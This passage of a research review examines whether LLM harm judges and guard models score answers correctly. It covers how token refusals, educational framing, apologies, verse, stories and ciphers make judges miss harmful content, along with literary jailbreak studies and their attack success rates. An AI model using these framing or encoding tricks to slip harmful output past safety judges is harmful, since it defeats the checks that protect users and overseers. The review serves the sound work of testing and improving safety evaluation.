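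*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) changed the blank lines, spacing and indentation of HarmBench answers. Four judges gave the expected label to only 50% to 62% of the altered answers on average, depending on the type of change. However, they gave it to only 68% of exact duplicates and 72% of paraphrases, so layout can't account for all of the errors. The test also started from just ten answers, which makes it weak evidence that layout matters.

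### Nine wrappers, eight judges

*Style Over Substance* used 600 JailbreakBench answers from four target models. The benchmark's classifier labeled half of them harmful and half refusals. Six wrappers made harmful answers sound safe, and three made refusals sound dangerous. A byte-by-byte check confirmed that the original text was intact in all 2,700 wrapped answers.

The table shows flip rates in percent for five of the eight judges. The first six wrappers apply to harmful answers and the last three to refusals. "Tone" marks wrappers that only comment, and "claim" marks those that also assert something new. Two columns show the same model with different rubrics.

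| Wrapper | Adds | GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | Llama Guard 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | tone | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Ethical reflection | tone | 4.8 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Imitation of reasoning | tone | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Closing moral warning | tone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
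| Educational context | claim | 1.0 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Token refusal | claim | 19.9 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Closing lecture | tone | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Mention of dangerous topics | claim | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Announcement of compliance | claim | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| *Noise floor* | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The token refusal declines the request, then introduces the unchanged harmful answer as hypothetical. This wrapper flipped 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct verdicts on harmful answers (19.9%), while only two verdicts moved the other way. It flipped 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct verdicts. Llama Guard 4 was more vulnerable to a sentence presenting the answer as course material, which flipped 34 of its 277 correct verdicts (12.3%). For OpenAI's guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, no wrapper flipped more than 1.2%, which is below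 the model's own noise floor. A guard model can therefore resist all nine wrappers, but researchers can't assume that a particular one does.

Scoring each answer several times would not have helped much. When GPT-4o-mini scored the answers with a token refusal, the flip rate was still 18.2% after taking the majority of three verdicts on each answer. Llama Guard 4 was even more consistent across attempts. Under the educational wrapper, 11.9% of its correct verdicts flipped all three times.

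Some wrappers made judges stricter. With a disclaimer before each answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged ten harmful answers that it had previously missed and still flagged all those it had caught before. The closing moral warning similarly led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful answers that it had missed. Perhaps a warning that the material is dangerous sometimes makes a judge more likely to flag it.

Flip rates also varied by target model. The token refusal flipped 39% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on answers from Vicuna-13B and 26% on answers from Llama-2-7B, but only 8% on answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. If real answers often opened with such refusals, this judge would make some target models look safer than others for reasons unrelated to content. The study could not confirm that the wrappers changed the models' safety ranking, because judges called nearly all the harmful answers unsafe and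 the ranking was already unstable.

The effect also varied by topic. The same wrapper flipped 13 of 28 verdicts on disinformation and 15 of 34 on sexual content, but none of 17 on malware. Similarly, the educational wrapper changed none of Llama Guard 4's 15 verdicts on malware. A plausible explanation, given in the paper, is that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code, though the malware samples are small.

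In the study's human check, two annotators found the content unchanged in all 145 wrapped answers they examined, and confirmed 90 of 100 sampled flips as judge errors. In the other ten, the benchmark had labelled an answer a refusal when it contained usable harmful content. The check is somewhat weak because one annotator was an author of the paper and the other labelled only 40 of the items.

About half of the sampled flips came from the eighth judge, a list of refusal phrases. Its results are hard to reconcile with its description. The token refusal contains "I'm sorry", one of the listed phrases, so it should have flipped the judge's verdicts on harmful answers, but it flipped none. A line announcing compliance, which removes no refusal phrase, flipped all 287 of the judge's correct verdicts on refusals. These results don't affect the figures for the language-model judges, but they leave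 fewer human-checked flips to support those figures.

### Tone or claim?

A token refusal arguably changes what the whole message asserts as well as its style, and so does a false statement that the material belongs to a university course. The study therefore reports tone-only wrappers separately. Overall, they flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, compared with 6.2% and 5.3% for wrappers that added a claim. They flipped at most 0.6% of correct verdicts for each of the other language-model judges.

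The tone-only effects are four to five times the noise floors of the two vulnerable judges, but the evidence for them is weaker. The largest, 4.8% for the ethical reflection on GPT-4o-mini, comes from 14 verdicts that moved towards "safe" and five that moved towards "unsafe". A split at least this uneven would occur by chance 6.4% of the time, even before correcting for multiple tests. But the judge had scored the original version of each of the 14 answers three times and given the same verdict each time, so ordinary noise is unlikely to explain all 14 changes.

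The objection also matters less for harm scoring than it might elsewhere. If a model declines a request and then fulfils it, the model has still complied and the reader still gets all of the harmful content, so the correct label is "unsafe" whether harm means willingness to comply or actionable content. The claim-adding results are therefore good evidence of judge error, but not of sensitivity to tone alone.

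### Why apologies and refusals mislead judges

Safe answers often begin with an apology, so a judge may learn to associate apologies with safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 models as judges that picked the safer of two answers or declared a tie. The answers came from five models and covered misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexual content and child sexual abuse material.

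In the first test, the researchers paired each answer with a copy that began with an apologetic refusal. They treated the two as equally safe, so the correct verdict was a tie. They scored each judge by subtracting the percentage of comparisons the original won from the percentage the apologetic copy won. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 points (the paper's text gives "up to 98%"), GPT-4o scored 83 and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46. Command R Plus was almost neutral at −2, and the smaller Command R chose the original more often, scoring −49.

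These figures are much larger than the flip rates in *Style Over Substance*, but they measure something different. When two answers are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison. A judge with that preference might still label both versions unsafe if it scored them separately.

The second, more realistic test compared answers from two different models, with the apology added to all of one model's answers. The apology changed that model's win rate by more than two points for nine of the 11 judges. The largest change was 15 points, again with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Rewriting one model's answers to be longer changed the win rate by at most two points.

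A judge's agreement with human preferences did not predict how well it resisted apologies. Command R Plus agreed with people on only 62% of pairs, the joint lowest figure, compared with 67% for GPT-4 Turbo, yet it was among the judges least affected by the apology. Many safe answers in a typical test set contain apologies, so a judge that relies on apologies can score well without recognising harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried three panels of judges. The most robust panel combined models with opposite biases, but apologies still influenced it.

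In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the problem in the training data of guard models. WildGuard's training set contains 21,286 answers to harmful requests, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "harmless". In the training set for GuardReasoner, another family of guard models, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. A guard model that learns to treat refusal language as proof that an answer is harmless will almost never be wrong during training.

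To see whether guard models had learned this shortcut, the researchers inserted a one-sentence refusal at the start, middle or end of harmful answers. They tried three wordings and counted a failure if any changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. When the refusal came at the start, WildGuard failed on 37.7% of the harmful answers. Three control sentences, including an irrelevant fact about geography, changed its verdict on only 0.7%. One of the three refusals was enough to produce all of WildGuard's failures.

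The denominator of these percentages includes harmful answers that the guard model had already missed, so the percentages are not flip rates in the sense used by *Style Over Substance*. WildGuard caught only 67.4% of the harmful answers in their original form. Dividing by only the answers it caught gives a flip rate of about 56%.

In 38% of the cases where an inserted sentence changed WildGuard's harm label, its separate refusal label still marked the answer as compliance, so mistaking answers for refusals does not fully explain its failures.

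A judge that resisted one change of presentation didn't always resist another. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which coped well with stories, failed on 6.4% of the answers with a refusal at the start, close to the 4.3% for control sentences. With the refusal at the end, the rate rose to 10.6%, and to 23.9% on a second dataset. In the experiment by Eiras and colleagues, WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers, but it missed all 50 harmful answers when the researchers placed long refusals before and after them.

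Two guard models trained on a more varied dataset, Aegis2, did much better. Inserted refusals changed 5.6% and 4.9% of their verdicts, compared with 5.3% and 3.6% for control sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 additional safe answers, many of which explain the potential harm, suggest an alternative or redirect the conversation instead of just refusing. The two models' better results support the training-data explanation but do not prove it, because the guard models differ in other ways and Feng and colleagues did not retrain the same model on balanced data.

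The shortcut is at least partly separable from ordinary refusal recognition. Permanently switching off a small set of internal components in seven guard models cut their average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%. WildGuard's fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, while its recall on unaltered harmful answers rose from 67.4% to 72.0%. On average, the five models that report refusals still recognised them almost as well as before. The repair requires access to a model's weights, so researchers cannot apply it to a commercial judge such as GPT-4o-mini.

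### Telling the judge to ignore style

Changing the rubric can be a relatively easy way to make a judge less sensitive to style. *Style Over Substance* tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge on the same answers with two rubrics. The general rubric told the judge to assess content rather than tone, and warned that an initial refusal followed by operational detail still counts as unsafe. The second rubric, a much shorter one modelled on StrongREJECT, told the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to grade only whether the answer contained specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. With this content-only rubric, the flip rate from adding a token refusal fell from 19.9% to 1.7%.

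It is unclear why the shorter rubric worked better, since the general one already warned explicitly about this trick. The two differ in length, wording and definition of harm, and the experiment did not vary these separately. Zhang's comparison of 12 judge prompts showed that wording alone can matter a great deal. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found a smaller effect in judges that assess the actions of AI agents. Rewording a safety policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the changes produced by repetition alone, although annotators had certified the versions as equivalent. Rewording had no such effect on GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge they tried.

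The content-only rubric may also make some verdicts less consistent. On refusals followed by a stern lecture, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 0.4% under the general rubric to 2.3% under the content-only one. The difference is only a few answers, but it suggests that a rubric should be tested on harmless answers too.

How much a rubric helps depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted the token refusal with the general rubric, so they had little room to improve with a different one. Llama Guard 4 ran in its standard format without either rubric, so the experiment doesn't show whether content-only instructions would fix its susceptibility to educational framing. GPT-4o-mini improved enough that researchers should try a content-only rubric before replacing it as the judge.

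### Can researchers change style without changing content?

The main weakness of rewriting is that it may change the meaning. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models on short texts that a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, had rewritten in styles including Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. Among texts that a guard model had confidently scored as unsafe, 20% to 85% received a different label in at least one styled version, depending on the guard model. Among confidently safe texts, the range was 6% to 49%.

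Those figures may overstate the effect of style, because a single changed label among all the versions of a text was enough to count, and some versions differed in meaning. In one example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard 3's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The new sentence lets authorised people in, so a higher score is reasonable.

The small model that rewrote the texts also checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested this checker on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted had ratings high enough to count as nearly equivalent. A stricter setting raised this to 92%, but the checker then rejected more than 90% of the nearly equivalent pairs.

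The storytelling experiment has a better safeguard, because a person relabelled every rewritten answer. But the only labels were safe and unsafe, so a story could still be labelled harmful even if its instructions had become vaguer. The HarmBench classifier's rules don't count vague answers as harmful, so some of the classifier's 12 extra misses might reflect a real loss of detail. Asking annotators to also rate how specific each version was would have helped to settle this.

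Wrapping keeps the harmful text word for word, which makes its results easier to interpret. If adding a fixed sentence flips a verdict well above the noise floor, the judge has almost certainly made a mistake. But the nine wrappers in *Style Over Substance* cover only a small part of style, since they don't change the content's order, vocabulary or narrator. The two most effective wrappers also combine several elements, such as a refusal and a hypothetical framing, which the study did not test separately.

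The two main experiments also can't be combined into a general ranking of judges, because they have no judge in common. Eiras and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, and *Style Over Substance* tested Llama Guard 4. The chat models in *Style Over Substance* were mostly small or mid-priced. The studies don't show whether Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted the wrappers, would also recognise harm in a story, or whether the strongest current models would do better.

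The storytelling test is nevertheless closer to the unusual outputs that harm judges may have to score, and its result for the HarmBench classifier is hard to dismiss. The result may even understate the difficulty, because the rewriting instructions preserved each answer's keywords. A judge could therefore still find harmful terms that an allegory would have replaced.

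## Can judges recognise harm expressed through metaphor, allegory or verse?

To find harm in an allegory, a judge must work out what the images stand for and then decide whether the hidden content is specific enough to count as harmful. Researchers have often tested whether language models understand figurative language, but rarely whether a model that understands it also gives the right safety verdict.

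### Do language models understand figures of speech?

Proverbs are a convenient test because their conventional meanings differ from their literal wording. *WISDOM* (2026), a multilingual proverb benchmark, finds that current models often give plausible explanations in widely used languages but are still unreliable on dialectal and culturally specific proverbs. *Beyond Understanding* (2025) similarly finds that models did 4.29% worse on average on Arabic proverbs than on English ones, and 10.28% worse on Egyptian idioms than on proverbs in standard Arabic.

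It is less clear how models arrive at correct interpretations. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested metaphor interpretation across several datasets, tasks and prompts, and according to its subtitle, surface features can "matter more than deep understanding". *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (2025) also treats the issue as unsettled. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) had models pick the moral of a fable from a list that included tempting wrong answers. The best models rejected their own earlier answers in roughly 20% of cases, depending on how the researchers framed the choice. A judge with this weakness might find the harm in an allegory under one prompt and deny it under another, though models newer than those tested may do better.

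Coded hate speech is closer to what harm judges deal with. *Cracking the Code* (2025) notes that detectors catch a high share of explicit hate, while implicit hate relies on rhetorical strategies that hide it. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared a model judge with human labels on text written by language models. The judge caught 92% of the hateful texts in both an older set of 7,838 texts and a new sample of 900, with a precision of 82% and 79% respectively. These figures combine explicit and coded hate, so the judge could have missed much more than 8% of the coded hate.

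Models can also rate the tone of a metaphor. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a psychology student rated the warmth and valence (how positive or negative something is) of 100 metaphors supplied by participants. Two model judges ranked the metaphors similarly to the student, with scores between 0.80 and 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. But tone is a poor guide to harm, since an allegory can describe something dangerous in warm terms.

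### Rating stories against proverbs

Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation*, came closer to testing a judge on allegory. They needed a model that could rate how faithfully a children's story conveys the meaning of a Persian proverb. Three graduate students rated 80 stories, half written by people and half by GPT-4.1, from 1 to 5 on this "relatedness" and four other criteria. Eight candidate judges then rated the same stories.

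The study measures agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly. The main result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the selected judge, is 0.87 on relatedness, which is the reliability of the three students and Gemini as a group. Gemini's agreement with the students' average rating was 0.74.

| Judge | Agreement with the average human rating | Reliability of the group of four |
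|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

The group figure is high even for weak judges, because three of the four raters are people who agree with each other. Without any model, the students' reliability was 0.88. The standard formula for the reliability of $k$ equally good raters is

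$$R_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r},$$

where $r$ is the reliability of one rater. For three raters, a group reliability of 0.88 implies that $r$ is about 0.71. A fourth rater as consistent as the students would have raised the group's reliability to about 0.91, but adding Gemini left it slightly lower than before. Gemini's ratings do track human ones, though less closely than 0.87 suggests.

This kind of correlation is also unaffected by a judge being consistently harsher or more lenient than people, which matters when a cutoff turns ratings into safe-or-unsafe verdicts. When the correlation is adjusted to penalise such differences, Gemini's agreement with the average human rating falls from 0.74 to 0.69 and DeepSeek R1's from 0.59 to 0.47.

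The task was also easier than finding harm in an unfamiliar allegory, because the evaluation used a written explanation of each proverb. This is more like checking a poem against the plain request than searching it for an undisclosed meaning. Small differences between stories may be harder to rate. When Habibzadeh and colleagues had people compare 40 stories with revised versions, changes in the judge's scores correlated only weakly with human preferences. The strongest correlation, for creativity, was 0.24 and was not statistically significant.

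### Why understanding does not ensure the right verdict

Even if a judge could explain the meaning of the earlier bread poem ("white dust and water quarrel, then embrace") when asked, it could still label the poem wrongly.

A judge may not look for a second meaning unless instructed to. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist in-group language, describes earlier work by Mendelsohn and colleagues on 300 antisemitic dog whistles, phrases whose hateful meaning only insiders are supposed to notice. Models explained the hidden meanings better when the prompt gave extra cues, such as a definition of a dog whistle. Few of the judge rubrics described so far mention hidden meanings.

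A judge can recognise that language is figurative without being able to tell whether it is harmful. In *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-4o labelled terms in English and Turkish sentences "Euphemistic" or "Literal". A model could get a perfect score on this task and still be a poor harm judge, because some euphemisms, such as "passed away", are harmless.

A judge can also recover the meaning but overestimate how useful the answer is. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) tested a defence that makes a model's failures less useful to an attacker. Six outside AI safety researchers rated answers for relevance, coherence and actionable guidance. The defence's decoy texts resembled harmful answers when assessed by automated judges, but gave the reader less practical help. The decoys were not necessarily figurative, but a vague allegory on a dangerous topic could mislead a judge in the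 same way.

Persuasive language can hide harm even when the content is literal. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) compared two judges with human labels on 400 answers to unstyled requests. GPT-4.1 missed 24 unethical answers and a Qwen model missed six. The missed answers typically involved rhetorical framing, misinformation or subtle persuasion, whereas the judges agreed with the human labels on direct harmful instructions. An allegory that praises violence would probably be at least as hard to judge.

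### How three studies scored literary jailbreaks

Some of the most widely reported success rates for literary attacks come from Icaro Lab, an Italian research group. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) took 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and used DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite each one in verse. They gave both versions to 25 target models, which produced about 60,000 answers. The attack success rate was 8.08% for the prose requests, 43.07% for the verse ones and 62% for another 20 poems written by hand.

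In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) hid harmful content in 40 short cyberpunk stories and asked 26 models for a literary analysis, reporting an attack success rate (ASR) of 71.3%. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) disguised AILuminate requests in five ways, including as theological debates and stream-of-consciousness memoirs. Across 31 models, the ASR was 3.84% for the original requests and about 55% for the disguised ones.

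| | Poetry | Tales | Humanities benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Bisconti and colleagues | Bisconti and colleagues | Galisai and colleagues |
| ASR, plain requests | 8.08% | None reported | 3.84% |
| ASR, disguised requests | 43.07% | 71.3% | 55.14% |
| Judges | GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking | Same as poetry | GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 |
| What the judges read | Not stated | Not stated | Answer only |
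| Human check | 600 answers | 5% of answers | Unclear cases only |
| Published agreement with people | None | None | None |

Galisai and colleagues also give an "overall" ASR of 55.75%. This cannot be the average over original and disguised requests, because it is higher than the rate for either group, so the 55.14% figure is safer to compare with 3.84%.

It is also unclear which stories the 71.3% figure covers. One table in the tales study gives almost the same rate for all 40 stories, while the captions of others attribute 71.3% to the ten most successful ones. A rate from only the ten best would overstate how well the method usually works. The numbers fit the full set better. The two Qwen models have a combined ASR of 91.2%, which is possible with 80 answers (73 unsafe) but not with 20. Still, some models' individual rates, such as 94%, are impossible with 40 answers, and Claude Opus 4.1's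 safe and unsafe shares add up to only 90%.

### The majority vote and the rubric

In all three studies, each judge labels an answer safe or unsafe, and the majority decides. Majority voting prevents one erratic judge from determining the result, but it helps much less when the judges make the same mistakes.

All three papers also state that people review any answer without a two-out-of-three majority. But when three judges each choose between two labels, at least two must agree, so the rule could apply only if a judge failed to return a label, for example by refusing the task. People also review answers "flagged for uncertainty", but the papers do not explain how a judge limited to two labels would flag uncertainty, or how many answers people reviewed for this reason.

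The rubric in the poetry study labels an answer unsafe if it meets any of five conditions. Four concern actionable content that would help someone cause harm: instructions, technical details, substantive advice, and workarounds. The fifth, "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request", concerns willingness to comply.

The rubric's examples make the combination harder to apply. One of the two safe examples begins, "The poem describes a complex process metaphorically", and adds a general remark about structured systems needing timing and controlled environments. "Safe" is a reasonable label under the first four conditions because the answer contains no usable detail. But the model has neither refused nor objected, so a judge could well call the answer compliant engagement, and two judges who follow the rubric carefully could disagree.

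The bread poem raises the same problem, because it is as vague as the safe example but a model that wrote it would have complied with the request. The examples also don't show how to score a metaphorical answer that contains a usable recipe. The only example that mentions metaphor is safe, while both unsafe ones openly offer a technical description or a step-by-step protocol. If the judges saw these examples, they might have learned to treat figurative language as a sign of safety.

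The tales study uses almost the same rubric as the poem study but drops the condition about compliant engagement. Bisconti and colleagues describe an "escalation" from 62% for handwritten poems to 71.3% for tales. The two rates come from different rubrics, although the change should have lowered the tales rate.

A larger problem with the tales is that an answer may mostly repeat what the user supplied, because the published template puts harmful content in the story and asks the model to explain it in detail. Some definitions count such repetition as harm and others do not. The rubric does not require the answer to add anything, and a judge could not check for additions unless it also read the story.

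### The human check in the poetry study

Bisconti and colleagues had five annotators label 600 answers, chosen to cover different models, types of harm and kinds of request. The annotators produced 2,100 labels, an average of 3.5 per answer. Elsewhere, the paper states that people rated 5% of all outputs. There were about 60,000 outputs, so 5% would be about 3,000. Neither the 600 answers (1%) nor the 2,100 labels (3.5%) match that figure.

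A sample of 600 answers could still have been very informative. It is just large enough for one answer from every combination of the 25 models, 12 types of harm and two kinds of request. Of the 300 responses to verse in such a sample, the judges would have labelled about 129 unsafe. If people had confirmed 90% of those labels, the margin of error would have been about five percentage points.

The paper reports "strong agreement" between the annotators and the judges but gives no percentage, kappa or error rate, and it has no appendix that might contain them. The team also measured how often the judges agreed with each other and how well people agreed, but published neither result. By comparison, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) checked a GPT-4 judge on only 100 answers and reported 92.0% agreement with the majority of three experts, a false positive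 rate of 4.8% and a false negative rate of 13.2%.

Overall agreement could be high even if judges mislabelled many responses to verse, because most responses to the prose requests were probably clear refusals, which are easy to label. Responses to verse and responses to prose therefore need separate error rates.

The paper also does not report whether human reviewers could overturn the judges' vote, or how often they did. It states that the team settled disagreements by hand, but also that an answer counts as unsafe only if at least two judges labelled it so.

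The same lab later checked one model more thoroughly. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) sent 1,197 prose requests and 1,200 verse requests to Qwen3-14B and used the same three judges. They report human validation of all outputs, with an ASR of 10.44% for prose and 46.92% for verse. The gap of 36 points is close to the 35 points in the original study, which makes it less likely that judge error produced most of the effect. How much less likely depends on whether people labelled the outputs independently, which is a stronger check, or reviewed an existing verdict.

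### Judges that are also targets

All three judges in the poetry study were also among the 25 target models, so they scored some of their own answers. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the verse requests. Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, criticises using models both to write the poems and to judge the answers as a source of "algorithmic circularity". The lab chose not to publish the poems, which makes the problem harder for outsiders to investigate.

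A judge might be lenient towards its own answers. It might also miss the same danger twice. If DeepSeek-R1 answered a poem because it did not recognise the danger, it might overlook that danger again when judging the answer. Both problems would lower the measured ASR.

The published rates for individual models suggest that self-judging had little effect on the average. DeepSeek-R1, one of the three judges, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 67.57% on verse, well above the average, so its role as a judge did not noticeably lower its own rate. Excluding all three judges as targets raises the average ASR from 8.1% to 8.3% for prose and from 43.1% to 43.7% for verse. The judges could still share a weakness in scoring the other 22 models, which this calculation would not detect.

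The humanities benchmark has the same overlap, with all three judges also serving as targets. DeepSeek-V3.2 also rewrote the requests.

### What the judges read

The poetry study does not state whether the judges read the original request, the verse version or only the answer, although this choice can change their verdicts. It also does not state which request the annotators saw, though they used the same rubric as the judges.

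Galisai and colleagues publish their judge prompt, which includes the model's answer but not the request. One condition for an unsafe label is that the answer agrees to a harmful request and gives useful details, so the judge has to guess what the request was. This is a serious limitation for harms that depend on context. On disguised requests, the attack success rate (ASR) was 62.36% for defamation and 68.99% for election advice, but a judge may be unable to tell from an answer alone whether a claim is defamatory or election advice is harmful.

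The prompt also biases the judge towards "unsafe" in borderline cases. To count as safe, an answer must meet every condition on a list that includes explicitly or implicitly refusing the request. Suppose a model receives a theological debate that conceals a request for bread and responds with a vague sermon on patience. The sermon contains no instructions and does not refuse the request, so it is neither clearly unsafe nor clearly safe. The judge must then apply the prompt's rule for such cases: "When uncertain, classify as UNSAFE".

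Counting doubtful cases as unsafe probably affects plain and disguised requests differently. Models refuse most of the plain requests, and judges can easily label a refusal safe. A disguised request is more likely to produce a long interpretation that is neither a refusal nor a usable answer. The rule could therefore raise both groups' rates and also widen the gap between them.

The judges rated many responses to literary requests safe. In the humanities benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ASR of 9.2% on disguised requests and Gemini 3 Flash had 81.0%. In the poetry study, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 2.27% on prose to 0.60% on verse. These differences are good evidence that some models resist the attacks much better than others, but weaker evidence of how harmful the other models' answers are, because a judge that only separated refusals from all other responses could produce the same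 pattern.

### Are the reported rates a lower bound?

Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that full human annotation would probably change their absolute rates, though they expect the relative effect to be stable. But they argue that their rates "likely represent a lower bound", because their evaluation was deliberately conservative about calling answers unsafe. As evidence, they cite their attack success rate of 8.08% on the original requests, compared with 20.11% in MLCommons's own evaluation.

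That comparison is suggestive at best. According to the paper, MLCommons used a different evaluator whose thresholds could not be fully reproduced. The lower rate also comes from prose requests, and a judge that sets a high bar for calling plain answers unsafe may set a lower one for responses to poems.

The reported rates could instead be too high. The paper cites research showing that model judges tend to label too many answers unsafe, which would inflate the rates unless the paper's rubric or human review corrected for it. Counting compliant engagement as unsafe could also raise them.

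The lower-bound claim would be more convincing if many of the answers were figurative, because the judges might then have missed harm expressed through imagery, much as the HarmBench classifier missed harm in stories. The study does not provide the two error rates needed to tell whether these misses would outweigh the false alarms.

### Little direct evidence on figurative answers

All three studies used literary requests, but most of the answers were probably literal. Each poem in the poetry study ends with an explicit instruction. The published example, a harmless substitute about a baker, asks the model to describe how to make a layered cake. Some models may have replied in verse, but the paper does not report how many. The requests in the tales study ask for detailed explanations of parts of the story. Galisai and colleagues designed their tasks to produce outputs similar to what a direct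 question would produce, such as a protocol.

This makes the high success rates more credible in one respect, because a judge does not need to understand metaphor to recognise a step-by-step protocol. It also means the rates provide almost no evidence about whether judges can find harm in a poem. The main doubts about the three studies concern vague answers, repeated content and missing context.

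There is some reason to expect judges to struggle with figurative answers. Sorokoletova and colleagues changed individual features of requests to see what made Qwen3-14B answer them. When they added rhyme to 30 prose requests that the model had refused, it gave seven unsafe answers, but in those cases the rhyme had forced them to replace typically blacklisted words. Restoring harmful terms to the poems made the model more likely to refuse. If judges rely on similar words, they would miss harm in an answer that keeps the poem's vocabulary. The experiment tested only refusals by a target model, so this remains a hypothesis about judges.

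A figurative answer may also contain less harm. In the proverb study, Habibzadeh and colleagues found that models, especially smaller ones, often wrote fluent stories that did not faithfully convey the proverb's meaning. A target model that turns dangerous instructions into an allegory could similarly lose the details that made them dangerous. In that case, a "safe" verdict might be correct even if the judge did not understand the allegory.

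Testing this would require a set of answers that are themselves figurative, labelled by people who understood them and assessed how much usable content they contained. None of the three Icaro Lab studies reports a judge's error rate on such a set. GPT-5 agreed with people at 0.81 on proverbs, which suggests that a strong model could do reasonably well, but that study used children's stories with known morals, and no rater had to judge whether a story was dangerous.

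## Can judges score answers that are encoded, hidden in a pattern or written as code?

Unlike an allegory, an encoded answer normally has one exact solution, and a judge that recovers the hidden text can score it like any other answer. The judge can go wrong by failing to recover the text, or by recovering it and still returning "safe".

### Failing to read and failing to act

Suppose a model writes the forbidden bread recipe in cipher. A judge that can't decode the cipher will miss the recipe, and training on thousands more labelled recipes won't help because the judge has no way to connect the letters with a recipe. It needs a decoder, which could be a more capable model or a program that reverses the cipher first. Another judge might be able to decode the cipher but miss the recipe because it has learned to flag only plain text. More training examples with correct verdicts, or a clearer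 rubric, could fix that. Both judges would have the same false negative rate, so developers can't tell from the rate alone which repair to make.

Some models fall between these two cases. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested ten open models, as targets rather than judges, on harmful requests written in Arabic or Hindi with Latin letters, or in English with digits replacing some letters. One test showed a model the respelled request with four similar candidate meanings and measured which one it considered most likely. The model wrote no reply, so a refusal could not interfere. Qwen3-4B identified the meaning of Arabic requests in Latin letters 78.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when it had to answer the same requests, it refused only 5% of them, compared with 94% when they were in Arabic script.

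Telling the models to decode each request and then answer their own decoding raised refusals in 11 of 15 combinations of model and spelling. It closed up to 79% of the gap and helped more where the decoding was better. Harm judges are language models too, so some may be able to decode an answer when asked but not do so when asked only for a verdict. Bin Safi did not test this.

### Two guard models and 19 encodings

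Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to separate the two failures by examining the internals of two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and encoded each in 19 ways. Twelve were ciphers or other character codes, two changed the order of the text, and five made surface changes, such as swapping letters for lookalikes or inserting invisible characters.

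In plain text, one guard blocked 98 of the 100 harmful requests and the other blocked 99. Across the 12 ciphers and codes, WildGuard blocked none, and Llama Guard 3 blocked only two requests, both in the same cipher. Most surface changes reduced blocking much less. With lookalike letters, Llama Guard 3 blocked 92 requests and WildGuard blocked 75. But with one other surface change, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none.

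A guard would let the ciphers through if it could not read them, or if it read them but did not act on the content. To find out which had happened, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a guard computes internally while processing a text. They trained it to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain text, then applied it unchanged to the encoded versions. If it still worked, the harmful content had probably reached the guard's internal state despite the encoding.

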